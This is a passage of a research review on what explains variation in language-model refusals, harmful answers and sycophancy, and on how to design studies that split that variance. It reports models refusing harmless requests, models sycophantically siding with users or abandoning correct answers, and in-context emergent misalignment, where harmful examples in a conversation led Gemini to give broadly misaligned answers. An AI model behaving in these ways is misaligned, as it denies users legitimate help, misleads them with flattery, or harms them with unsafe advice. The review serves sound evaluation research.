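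## What explains variation in refusals and harmful answers?

No study seems to have crossed system prompts with harmful or borderline questions, sampled repeated answers, and reported all four variance components. Existing studies each measure some of these components, and a few report enough data to estimate the split roughly.

### Two designs that come close

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt most thoroughly. They gave ten open-weight models the same harmful and harmless requests under 72 system prompts, which covered eight types at three levels of clarity, with three wordings of each. But before the analysis, they reduced all the answers for each combination of model, type and clarity to one score for willingness to refuse. This score combines the answers to different requests, so the study doesn't estimate how much of the variation comes from the question.

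The reported 28.6% for the type of system prompt is a partial share, which leaves out the variation that the other factors explain. Partial shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, as this one does with the 94.2% for the choice of model. Based on the published test statistics, the choice of model accounts for roughly 90% of all the variation in willingness to refuse, and the type of system prompt accounts for about 2%.

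That 2% still reflects a consistent effect, since all 13 models were more likely to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. For a model of typical ability, the average difference means refusing 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design, five times each, under a single system prompt. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. A smaller test used four other system prompts with five models and 36 of the questions. The ranking of providers stayed the same, but refusal rates changed between system prompts by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points for three of the models and by at most 6.7 points for the other two, both from Anthropic.

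The system prompt's effect depended heavily on the model. Weidener and colleagues suspect that refusals by Anthropic's models came from the service they used to access the models rather than from case-by-case reasoning, because 99.8% of these refusals had the same recorded reason. If a separate filter makes the decision, the system prompt can have little influence on it. The researchers report ranges instead of variances, so their results can't be converted into shares of the variation.

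### Model, task, persona and wording in false refusals

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. They tested 16 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on three labeling tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Each prompt mentioned one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and used one of nine wordings.

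The persona was part of the question. For example, a prompt might ask how a Muslim person would label a text. This is different from assigning the model a character in a system prompt or describing the user. The study did not vary the system prompt.

Testing every text with all 135 combinations of persona and wording would have taken about 1.7 million answers per model. The researchers instead drew ten combinations at random for each text, which reduced the number to about 127,000. This Monte Carlo method, which estimates a result from a random sample, works well for average effects because each persona and wording still appears with thousands of texts. They ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so the study doesn't measure how much answers vary by chance.

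The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The researchers ranked these factors using a measure based on Wasserstein distance, which describes how far one distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, a factor's score is the average gap between the overall refusal rate and the rate for each of its options, such as each model.

The published refusal rates also allow a rough split of the variance, if the three tasks count equally:

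| Source | Average gap from the overall rate | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9.1 points | 27% |
| Task | 5.0 points | 5% |
| Persona | about 2 points | about 1% |
| Interaction of model and task | not measured | 14% |
| Everything else | not measured | 53% |

"Everything else" includes the wording, differences between texts and all other interactions. Two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, refused 77% and 87% of the offensiveness prompts, compared with an average of 5% for the other 14 models. Without these two, the model's share would fall from 27% to about 5% and the task's from 5% to 2%.

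Wording came last partly because its effects differed between models. Three of the nine wordings left the form of the answer open, and the other six asked for only a label. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open prompts and almost none of the others. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the open prompts but 77% on average, so it must have refused more of the label-only prompts. Opposite effects like these cancel out when each factor is measured separately. Under Messing's standard, a change in the answer format doesn't count as a rewording.

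The ranking also compares the 15 personas only with one another, so it leaves out the effect of mentioning any persona at all. That effect was large for Qwen1.5-32B, which refused 17.3% of prompts that mentioned a persona on the offensiveness task and none that didn't. The average hides differences between models. For example, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 48% of prompts about a Black person, while the Gemma 2 models refused 9%.

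### Why logistic coefficients are not variance shares

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which gives each model, task, persona and wording a coefficient in log-odds. The coefficient was 2.62 for a Black persona, 4.16 for the offensiveness task and −19.34 for Qwen2.5-32B. These coefficients don't measure shares of variance, so the largest ones don't necessarily correspond to the most important sources of variation.

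A coefficient compares one category with a baseline that the analyst chooses. Here the baseline model was Llama 2 13B, which refused more than any other, so the other models have negative coefficients, some very large. With a typical model as the baseline, most coefficients would be much closer to zero. The variance share would stay the same, because it depends on how far apart the categories are.

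The variance also depends on how common each category is. Suppose one persona in 15 has a coefficient of 2.62 and the rest have zero. If half the personas had that coefficient, the variance of the persona effects in log-odds would be four times as large.

The change in the refusal rate also depends on the starting rate, as with any effect in log-odds. A coefficient of 2.62 raises a rate of 50% to 93%, but a rate of 0.1% to only 1.4%, and the second change adds little variance on the probability scale.

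Coefficients become meaningless for a category with no refusals. Qwen2.5-32B never refused, so the fit keeps improving slightly as its coefficient becomes more negative, and the value of −19.34 is where the fitting procedure stopped. Qwen2.5-7B has the same coefficient although it refused 0.19% of the offensiveness prompts, which implies a coefficient of only about −8.

An analyst can estimate each factor's share of the variance from such a regression by taking the variance of its coefficients, weighted by how often each category occurs, and comparing it with the other variances on the latent scale. These shares leave out any interactions that the regression did not include.

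### Refusal and toxicity in four Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collected almost exactly the data needed for a four-part split. They asked Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan to say something about each of 240 social groups in China, using six instructions that ranged from friendly to hostile. System prompts assigned the models personas (about 85, judging by the total number of answers). The researchers sampled three answers for every combination at temperature 1, nearly 1.5 million in all.

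They then reduced the three answers to one result, counting a combination as a refusal only if the model refused all three times. A combination that the model refuses 80% of the time would count as a refusal only 51% of the time, and one that it refuses half the time would count as a refusal 12.5% of the time. Combining the answers this way discards the information about chance. However, the researchers have published the answers, so someone could still estimate all four components from them.

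Liu and colleagues describe the category of the social group as a dominant factor in refusals in all four models. The models refused most often when asked about groups defined by sexual orientation, race, disease or disability, and much less often when asked about groups defined by age or education. The instruction also had a strong effect, with more refusals of requests for something negative.

The effects of personas differed between models (an interaction between persona and model). Personas mostly lowered the refusal rate in Qwen and Ernie. In DeepSeek, several categories of persona raised it, while others lowered it or had little effect. The effects in Hunyuan were comparatively weak.

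The evidence that social groups have the largest effect comes from logistic regression coefficients, which have the limitations described above. The researchers also fitted separate regressions for persona, group and instruction, so the results cannot show whether a persona's effect depends on the group. The finding that sensitive groups led to more refusals in every model is well supported, but we don't know how much of the variance they explain.

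Another of the study's results probably reflects chance more than the researchers suggest. They sent a selection of prompts ten times each and report that refusals became rarer with repetition, falling in Qwen from about 30% to below 20%. They interpret this as weakening safeguards, but the model had no memory of earlier requests, so it could not have responded to the repetition. The decline would make sense if the researchers counted only prompts that the model had refused on every attempt so far. In that case, at least a third of the prompts that Qwen refused the first time got an answer in one or more of the next nine attempts.

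The inconsistency Larsen found in his tests also occurs in real use. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in deployed models, found one prompt that appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it nine times and answered it once.

In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues did the first large study of how assigned personas affect a model's toxicity, using ChatGPT. Automated software scored toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1. According to Liu and colleagues, some personas raised ChatGPT's toxicity to as much as six times the default level.

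In the Chinese models, the persona seems to have affected toxicity more than the social group did. The largest persona effect was about 0.145 points in Qwen and almost 0.40 in DeepSeek, while the largest effect of a social-group category was about 0.06 in Qwen and 0.13 in DeepSeek. These estimates come from linear regressions, so they are in the same units and easier to compare than log-odds, but they still depend on the baselines.

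Multiples such as "six times" are hard to compare between models because they depend on the starting level. Some negative personas raised toxicity more than 40-fold in Ernie, whose default level was close to zero, but by at most about 30% in Hunyuan. An increase from 0.005 to 0.2 is 40-fold and one from 0.2 to 0.4 is twofold, even though the second is slightly larger in absolute terms.

### Do rankings survive a change of system prompt?

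A developer choosing between models may care more about whether a system prompt changes which model does best than about how far it moves the scores. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HumanAgencyBench* for six behaviors that support users' control over their own lives, including leaving important decisions to the user, correcting misinformation and not encouraging emotional dependence. A low score indicates potentially harmful advice or conduct, rather than help with something dangerous.

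The researchers gave nine models from 2026 the same 600 tests under four system prompt conditions: no system prompt, a standard sentence asking for a helpful assistant, an instruction to support the user's autonomy, and an instruction to follow requests directly without unnecessary caveats or questions.

| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
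| None | 72.9 | 71.3 | 37.2 |
| Helpful | 73.9 | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| Autonomy | 78.6 | 83.2 | 46.6 |
| Direct | 72.1 | 66.3 | 32.3 |

The two Claude models were the top two under every system prompt, at least 21.4 points ahead of the rest, though Opus overtook Sonnet under the autonomy prompt. The ranking was less stable among the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.1 by 6.1 points under the autonomy prompt but lost to it by 4.1 points under the direct prompt.

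The model accounts for 89% of the variance in the 36 average scores, the system prompt for 10% and their interaction for 1%. Without the two Claude models, the shares would be 47%, 48% and 5%, because the other seven models differ much less from one another, while the system prompt moved their scores about as much as it did across all nine. Each score is an average over 600 tests, so the shares are weak evidence about single answers.

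The autonomy and direct prompts were meant to have opposite effects, so they exaggerate the effect of ordinary system prompts. Adding the standard "helpful" sentence changed no model's score by more than 3.9 points. The autonomy prompt also names three of the six behaviors, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores under it partly reflect instruction-following.

The effect of the system prompt also depended strongly on the type of question (an interaction). On tests of whether the model leaves important decisions to the user, the gap between the autonomy and direct prompts averaged 30.1 points and reached 51.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On tests of correcting misinformation, the gap averaged only 2.8 points and was negative for four of the nine models.

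Rankings of personas can also be stable across models. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give four open-weight models a range of personalities, and ranked the personalities by how often the models gave unsafe answers. The rankings from different models correlated at 0.71 to 0.96, so a personality that was relatively risky in one model was usually relatively risky in the others.

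This is compatible with the results for the Chinese models, where personas had different effects in different models. A ranking compares personas with one another, while the regressions on the Chinese models compared them with having no persona. The ranking could be identical in two models even if every persona raised the rate of unsafe answers in one and lowered it in the other. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, and since each ranking averages over many requests, it doesn't show whether a persona's effect depends on the request.

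### When narrow harmful examples lead to broad misbehavior

Text other than the system prompt and the question can also change how a model behaves. If a conversation contains examples of bad advice on one subject, some models start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this in-context emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect depends on how the model encounters the examples.

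Researchers drew ten sets of eight harmful answers about finance and ten about extreme sports. They gave each set to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two framings, as examples of how the assistant answers and as documents to consult. For each set and framing, they asked the model 64 other questions once each. With the finance sets, 30.6% of the model's answers were misaligned when the sets were framed as examples and 0.6% when they were framed as documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. The gap for sports was 31.6 points.

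The 640 answers per framing all came from the same ten sets and 64 questions, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about 3.6 points for finance. The researchers instead used a two-way bootstrap. They drew ten sets at random from their ten, allowing duplicates, did the same with the 64 questions, and recalculated the gap. After 20,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results ran from 19.8 to 41.1 points, a range about three times as wide as the one from the simple calculation. The wider range reflects that the gap might have been different with other examples and questions.

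The bootstrap shows how uncertain the gap is but doesn't divide the variance among its sources. With one answer per cell, the design can't separate chance from the interaction between examples and questions. The results suggest that the choice of examples mattered. For finance, the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points across sets of examples, a spread of 30 points, while chance differences between answers would typically produce a spread of no more than about 18. The effect also varied by question. The framing as examples produced more misaligned finance answers on 21 of the 35 questions in a stricter list, which excluded questions related to money, danger, health or crime.

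The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The framing had a clear effect on Gemini and Grok, but none on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

In a related test, adding a system message that marked the harmful material as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0 of 105 in each of four comparisons. Such a message would probably change little in a conversation without harmful material, so its share of the variance would depend on how many of the tested conversations contain such material.

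### Refusal, toxicity and harmful advice

The main source of variation can differ between refusals and harmful answers, even within the same models. In the Chinese models, refusals seemed to depend most on the subject of the question, and toxicity on the persona. This is plausibly because safety training teaches models to refuse requests on particular subjects, while toxicity depends partly on tone, which a persona sets directly.

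A persona's measured effect on toxicity can also include some of its effect on refusals, because Liu, Feng and colleagues scored toxicity only in answers that weren't refusals. Suppose a model refuses all questions about one group and answers mildly about the others. If a persona makes it answer questions about the first group rudely, its average toxicity rises partly because those answers are now included.

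A response can refuse a request and still give harmful guidance. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored the same responses for both, using three answers to each of 100 pairs of model and scenario. In scenarios about trafficking, 91.3% of the answers were strong refusals, but 14.7% gave substantive harmful guidance. These figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of the answers did both, and a study that counted only refusals would have recorded those answers as safe.

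For harmful content, the question can matter more than the model. In *SHARP*, the question accounted for 25.8% of the variation, and applying the same method to the published figures gives about 14% for the choice of model. The remaining 60% combines chance with the interaction between question and model. In the false-refusal study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the model mattered more, but that study compared three broad tasks rather than individual questions. It also included the two Llama 2 models, which made the differences between models unusually large.

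How models compare also depends on the benchmark. In Gringras's reliability analysis, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance. The judge can matter more than any of these factors. Messing found that differences between judge models were the largest source of variance in the safety benchmark AILuminate.

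## What explains variation in sycophancy?

A model may be sycophantic because of how the user phrases a message, which character the model plays or what information it has about the user. Researchers have mostly tested these influences separately and have not all measured the same behavior.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition of sycophancy applies to questions with a known answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

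A second definition is siding with the user in a conflict. Researchers take posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They keep the posts where readers decided the person was in the wrong, and count a model as sycophantic if it says they weren't. The readers may be mistaken, so some of these answers could reflect independent judgment.

The third definition is excessive affirmation, where a judge decides whether a reply uncritically endorses the user's view. Sympathy alone doesn't count. *From Preference Data to Personalization* narrows this to inappropriate agreement. Its judge is told whether each claim is valid, so agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error.

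The choice of measure can change the variance split even when the answers are the same. Suppose a tester asks each of 100 factual questions twice, suggesting a wrong answer once with "I think" and once with "we think". Without a suggestion, the model gets 40 questions wrong and 60 right. It still gets the 40 wrong with either wording. Of the 60, it switches to the suggested answer with both wordings on 10, only with "we think" on 20, and with neither on 30.

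| Source | All 100 questions, right or wrong | 60 known questions, gave in or not |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" or "we think" | 4% | 12.5% |
| Question | 79% | 62.5% |
| Interaction and chance | 17% | 25% |

The share for the user's phrasing triples because the second measure leaves out 40 questions on which the phrasing could make no difference.

### How the user frames the question

A framing adds something to a question, such as confidence or a plea for reassurance, rather than only rewording it. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight framings. One was neutral, and one asked the model to judge independently. In the other six, the user sounded certain, sounded unsure, sought reassurance, mentioned friends' support, was upset, or acknowledged that some people disagreed. The situations came from three datasets: requests for advice, Reddit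 conflicts, and statements with unsupported assumptions that the model had to accept or reject.

In a check on part of the data, Huang and colleagues found these changes in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points:

| Change from the neutral framing | Statements | Reddit conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +15.3 |
| User is upset | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| User asks for independent judgment | −19.6 | −4.2 |

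Other phrasings of the same cues gave results within three points of these. If the neutral framing and these three were equally common, and about half of all answers were sycophantic, the framings' average effects would explain about 9% of the variance in sycophancy for the statements but only 2% for the conflicts.

Average effects leave out the situations where a cue has an unusual effect. Huang and colleagues also report a sensitivity score, which is how often two framings of one situation get different labels. With yes-or-no labels, half of this score equals the variance among the framings of a situation. The total variance can't exceed 0.25, so the score gives a minimum for the share of variance within situations. That minimum is 47% for Llama 3.2 3B on the statements, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B on the advice questions and 24% for Qwen3 14B on the conflicts. Because the models differ, the gap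 between 47% and 24% may have little to do with how sycophancy is defined.

The researchers report no repeated runs, so these minimums combine the framing's average effect, its interaction with the situation, and chance. For the advice questions, the minimums also include errors by the judge, which agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, ran controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute to isolate the effect of framing on sycophancy. Models were more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain. Writing from the user's own perspective ("I believe") also increased it. Turning the statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

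Seo and colleagues asked 14 open-weight models 42,608 factual questions and added a correct or incorrect opinion in 21 framings. An incorrect opinion lowered accuracy most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the user presented it as shared with the model, as in "We think the answer is X". The next most effective framing attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Accuracy differed by at most two points between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. Framings that put pressure on the model or gave the user authority over it also made little difference.

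All the framings used the same questions, but the strongest one changed the task slightly by asking what "we" think. A model could reasonably take this as a request to report the group's opinion. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a comparison in which the user shares the opinion with a third person instead.

The question mattered at least as much as most framings. Models gave up a correct answer 43% of the time on the hardest geography questions and 11% of the time on the easiest. They also gave in more often on questions about people, the arts and sports than on equally difficult questions about history or science. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the results don't measure the effect of chance.

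Many framings may have had similar effects partly because they all contained the suggested answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the user's stance and the answer separately, and found that for short factual answers, naming the answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. He asked about both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. Each question had three forms and three endings, and he collected four repeats at temperature 1. The models could reply only yes or no. The table shows how often they agreed.

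| Form of the question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

If all nine cells are equally common, the ending and the form of the question each account for about 5% of the variance in single answers. The remaining 90% comes mostly from differences between models and between decisions, their interactions, and chance.

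Like the scaffold in Gringras's study, "right?" had opposite effects on different models. In the first form, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Within most model families, newer releases resisted it more, but this resistance did not extend to every kind of pressure. When users wrote that they had already settled on Luna and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all of them. For GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with the stated decision.

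The size and even the direction of an effect also depended on the neutral question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "right?" lowered agreement by 51 points in the third form but by only 2 when the question listed both names, because the model almost never agreed with the neutral version of that question. A study that subtracts a neutral baseline should therefore test more than one neutral question.

Parikh's result seems to conflict with that of Dubois and colleagues, since his models agreed more with the tentative user. Part of the reason is that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna *might* be better, and a model could agree with that for either name. In the third form, where this reading is less natural, the gap between the two endings was smaller but still 21 points. The stated decision, which is closer to what Dubois and colleagues tested, did raise agreement. Confidence therefore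 seems to affect agreement differently in a statement than in a request for confirmation.

### Deference, opinion or a habit of saying yes

When a model agrees with a user, it may be deferring to the user, giving its own view, or tending to say yes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) separated these explanations by having the user take opposite positions in different conversations. It tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics, with 20 repeats for each position. The message asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and give its genuine opinion.

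The model agreed with both sides on seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, at an average rate of 93%. On other topics it had a stable opinion. For example, it agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but usually rejected the opposite claim. A test that included only the first claim would have counted this as sycophancy. Across many topics, such opinions would make the question component look larger, although they are not evidence of deference.

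The model agreed with clearly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. When Buchan repeated the test with two other prompts, agreement on the seven topics fell to 5% with a neutral question and 2% with a request for an expert's honest assessment. A general habit of saying yes would probably have persisted with those prompts.

The choice among these three prompts accounts for about 80% of the variance in answers on the seven topics. This share is unusually large for two reasons. Buchan selected the topics because the model had agreed with both sides under the casual prompt, so other topics would show a smaller effect. The prompts also differed in several ways at once. The casual one contained "I think", while the expert one attributed the opinion to "a user". The system prompt was the same throughout, so the operator's instructions can't explain the drop.

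A habit of saying yes explains some of Parikh's results. When he had the models answer with A or B instead of yes or no, and alternated which letter meant yes, Phi-4's increase in agreement after "right?" shrank from 24 points to 6, and MythoMax's from 32 to 4. But of the 49 models that clearly agreed less after "right?" in the original test, 48 still did so with letters.

### Agreeable personas

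*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models playing 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. For each character, a model received the same 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement. Each model also used a 40-item personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was.

In nine models, the more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, but the personas were on average less sycophantic than a generic assistant. As with the rankings in *Persona Non Grata*, differences among personas don't show how personas compare with having no persona.

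Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of 36% as a generic assistant and an average of 5% with a persona. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with a published correlation of 0.87. This correlation implies that a persona one standard deviation more agreeable than average would have a rate of about 12%. If the relationship is linear, even the most agreeable persona possible would reach only about 24%, well below the generic assistant's rate.

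The researchers suggest that a persona gives a model a firmer basis for its answers. The scoring may also have contributed, because software looked for key phrases to decide whether the model agreed, and a character might express agreement less directly than an assistant does. Gemma 3 1B became more sycophantic with a persona, rising from 37% as a generic assistant to an average of 59%, so a developer can't assume that any persona will reduce sycophancy.

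The correlation of 0.87 means agreeableness explained 75% of the variance among the personas' averages in Llama 3.1 8B. It explained much less of the variance in single answers. The published means and standard deviations imply that all differences among the personas' averages together accounted for at least about 13% of that variance. The minimum was about 0.4% for GPT-OSS 20B and Yi 6B, and the median across models was around 5%. These are minimums because the researchers scored partial agreement as 0.5, which makes the total variance smaller than if every score were 0 or 1.

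As with the political and ADHD personas, these figures depend on which personas the researchers wrote. They chose the 275 personas to cover a wide range of agreeableness, the trait they most expected to matter. Ordinary product prompts would probably vary less in agreeableness. The comparison is also weak evidence of how adding one of these personas would affect a particular product, because the baseline was a single generic prompt.

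### Information about the user

An assistant with a memory feature may know a lot about the user before a conversation begins. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten scenarios based on Reddit conflicts, with and without information from each student's conversations. In one condition, all five models received the raw conversations, and in another, a short memory profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models found no fault with the user when they had this information.

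| Model | Rate without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

If Gemini gave half its answers with a profile and half without, the profile would account for about 20% of the variance in single answers.

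Much of the increase may not depend on facts about the student. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, the rate rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, close to the effects of the students' own conversations. In three models, memory profiles extracted from the students' conversations had much larger effects than the conversations themselves. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalize may matter more than the information itself.

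The study's design can't confirm this, because the profile always came with the instruction. A summary might also affect a model more than a long transcript does, because the relevant facts are easier to find. Separating these explanations would require testing the profile without the instruction, and the instruction with someone else's profile.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* comes closer to the second of these tests. It used 3,298 messages, each written for a particular synthetic user and designed to invite inappropriate agreement. With each message, the researchers gave 14 models that user's profile, another user's profile or no profile. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while the mismatched one changed it little. This suggests that the increase depended on whose profile was in the prompt, not just on having one there.

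The content of the profile therefore matters, at least for these messages. An instruction to personalize might still have a large effect when the profile contains something relevant, which would be an interaction between instruction and content. The two studies also used different models and definitions of sycophancy, so the gap between 7 and 45 points doesn't measure the effect of the instruction.

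The matching profile raised the rate in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The increase was smaller when 32,000 tokens of other conversation separated the profile from the user's message. It fell to 3.9 points with unrelated technical questions in between, and to 1.8 with conversations involving the same synthetic user, which had already supplied some of the information in the profile.

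A 7-point average increase accounts for less than 1% of the variance in single answers from all 14 models. The user's openness to disagreement would account for about 5%. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. But the two groups contained different messages, so unlike the comparison of profiles, this comparison doesn't hold the underlying question constant.

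Information about the user can also affect the two kinds of sycophancy differently. Besides the conflicts, Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political issues, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no clear difference on average, and improved the match only when the model could infer the student's politics correctly. For the conflicts, how well the model understood the student's personality made no clear difference.

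### Parts of the split that are still unknown

None of these studies separately reports how much variation comes from the system prompt, the question, their interaction and chance. Jain and colleagues collected suitable data for doing so, but only for system prompts that describe the user. They paired every memory profile with all ten scenarios and collected three answers per pair, for a total of 1,140 answers per model. They used regressions to estimate average effects, but the same answers could also be used to estimate how much the profiles differ from one another and whether a profile's effect depends on the scenario. With only ten scenarios, the estimate of how much questions vary would still be imprecise.

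A rough estimate from Parikh's data is that chance accounts for about half of the variance in a typical model's answers to the neutral question. He measured the effect of "right?" twice on 91 models, and it changed by 4 points on average between the two rounds. Each measurement compares two averages of 160 answers, so if chance caused all of the change, the sampling variance of a single answer would be about 0.10, compared with a total variance of about 0.19. The true share could be lower, because some models or the services running them may have changed between rounds. The estimate is also based on forced yes-or-no answers on matters of taste, where a model has little reason to prefer either reply.

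The largest gap in the evidence is about the model's persona. Shah and colleagues tested each of 275 personas on the same 4,950 messages, which is enough to estimate precisely how much average sycophancy differs between personas. But they collected only one answer for each combination of persona and message, and the models always chose the most likely next token. So we can't tell from their data how much of the remaining variance at ordinary temperatures comes from chance and how much comes from personas being sycophantic in response to some messages but not others.

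## How should such a study be designed, and how large must it be?

To measure all four parts, a study needs a crossed design with at least two answers per cell. The number of system prompts, questions and repeats it needs depends on the size of each variance component. Generalizability theory therefore works in two steps. A G-study estimates the components, as in the example with 200 answers. A D-study (decision study) then uses them to predict how precise other designs would be.

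### From components to a standard error

Suppose a tester wants to know a model's average sycophancy over all the system prompts and questions in the universe. The test has *a* system prompts, *b* questions and *n* repeats per cell. Its average score differs from the true average because it includes the average of *a* system-prompt effects, *b* question effects, *ab* interaction effects and *abn* sampling deviations. Averaging independent terms divides their variance by the number of terms, so:

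error variance = σ²(s)/*a* + σ²(q)/*b* + σ²(sq)/*ab* + σ²(e)/*abn*

The standard error is the square root of this. The table uses the components from the 200-answer example (0.5 for the system prompt, 1.0 for the question, 0.5 for the interaction and 1.0 for sampling) to compare ways to allocate 100 model calls.

| Design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 system prompt, 100 questions | 0.525 | 0.72 |
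| 5 system prompts, 20 questions | 0.165 | 0.41 |
| 5 system prompts, 10 questions, 2 repeats | 0.220 | 0.47 |
| 20 system prompts, 5 questions | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| 100 system prompts, each with a different question | 0.030 | 0.17 |

A tester who uses one system prompt would usually calculate the standard error by dividing the variance among the 100 answers by 100 and taking the square root. All the answers share the system prompt, so its effect adds nothing to that variance, which is about 2.5 and gives a standard error of 0.16. This is correct for a company that uses only that system prompt. For system prompts in general, the standard error is 0.72, and the tester's 95% confidence interval would contain the true average only about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions, the tester's standard error would fall to 0.016, but the standard error for system prompts in general would still be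 0.71.

The last design in the table gives the most precise average because no system prompt or question appears twice. But it can't separate the components, so it suits a tester who already knows them or only needs the average. It also requires 100 system prompts, which may be harder to get than 100 answers.

Experimental psychology has the same limit. *Power contours* (2019) points out that when every participant sees the same stimuli, the number of stimuli and the variation among them limit a study's statistical power, even with unlimited participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis ignores the variation among stimuli, adding participants raises the rate of the false alarms Clark described, up to 100%.

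### Judges as another source of error

Judges add variance components of their own, because one judge may be more lenient than another in general, or only on certain questions or under certain system prompts. As before, each component is divided by the number of levels of every facet it involves. With *k* judges, the variance in general leniency is divided by *k*, and the variance of the interaction between question and judge by *bk*.

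Suppose these two components are 0.2 and 0.3. With five system prompts, 20 questions and one judge, the standard error rises from 0.41 to 0.62. Having three judges score the same 100 answers would lower it to 0.49. Keeping one judge and asking ten times as many questions would lower it only to 0.55.

Messing estimated the judge components for the safety benchmark AILuminate. He had four models answer 36 harmful requests and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a request paired with a finished answer. Three judge models labeled every item safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judge's instructions and at three temperatures, eight times for each combination of wording and temperature. The 50,760 labels cost about $12.

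| Source | Share of variance in single labels | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's general leniency | under 1% | 43.8% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | under 5% | under 0.5% |

The first figure in the table is an estimate from his published results. The columns differ because averaging over 141 items divides the variance from the interaction by 141 but does not reduce the variance from the judge's general leniency. A source of error that is small for single labels can therefore dominate the error in a benchmark score.

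Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Nine times as many fully independent measurements would have cut it by 67%. Using all five wordings and eight repeats per judge would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 3%. Labeling fewer items with more judges reduced the error by 9% at no extra cost.

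When Messing repeated the analysis with three leading models as judges, the interaction between item and judge accounted for 60.6% of the variance in single labels, compared with 23.8% for the original three judges in the same check. This suggests that weak judging doesn't explain the disagreement, even though one of the original judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a smaller model than the other two.

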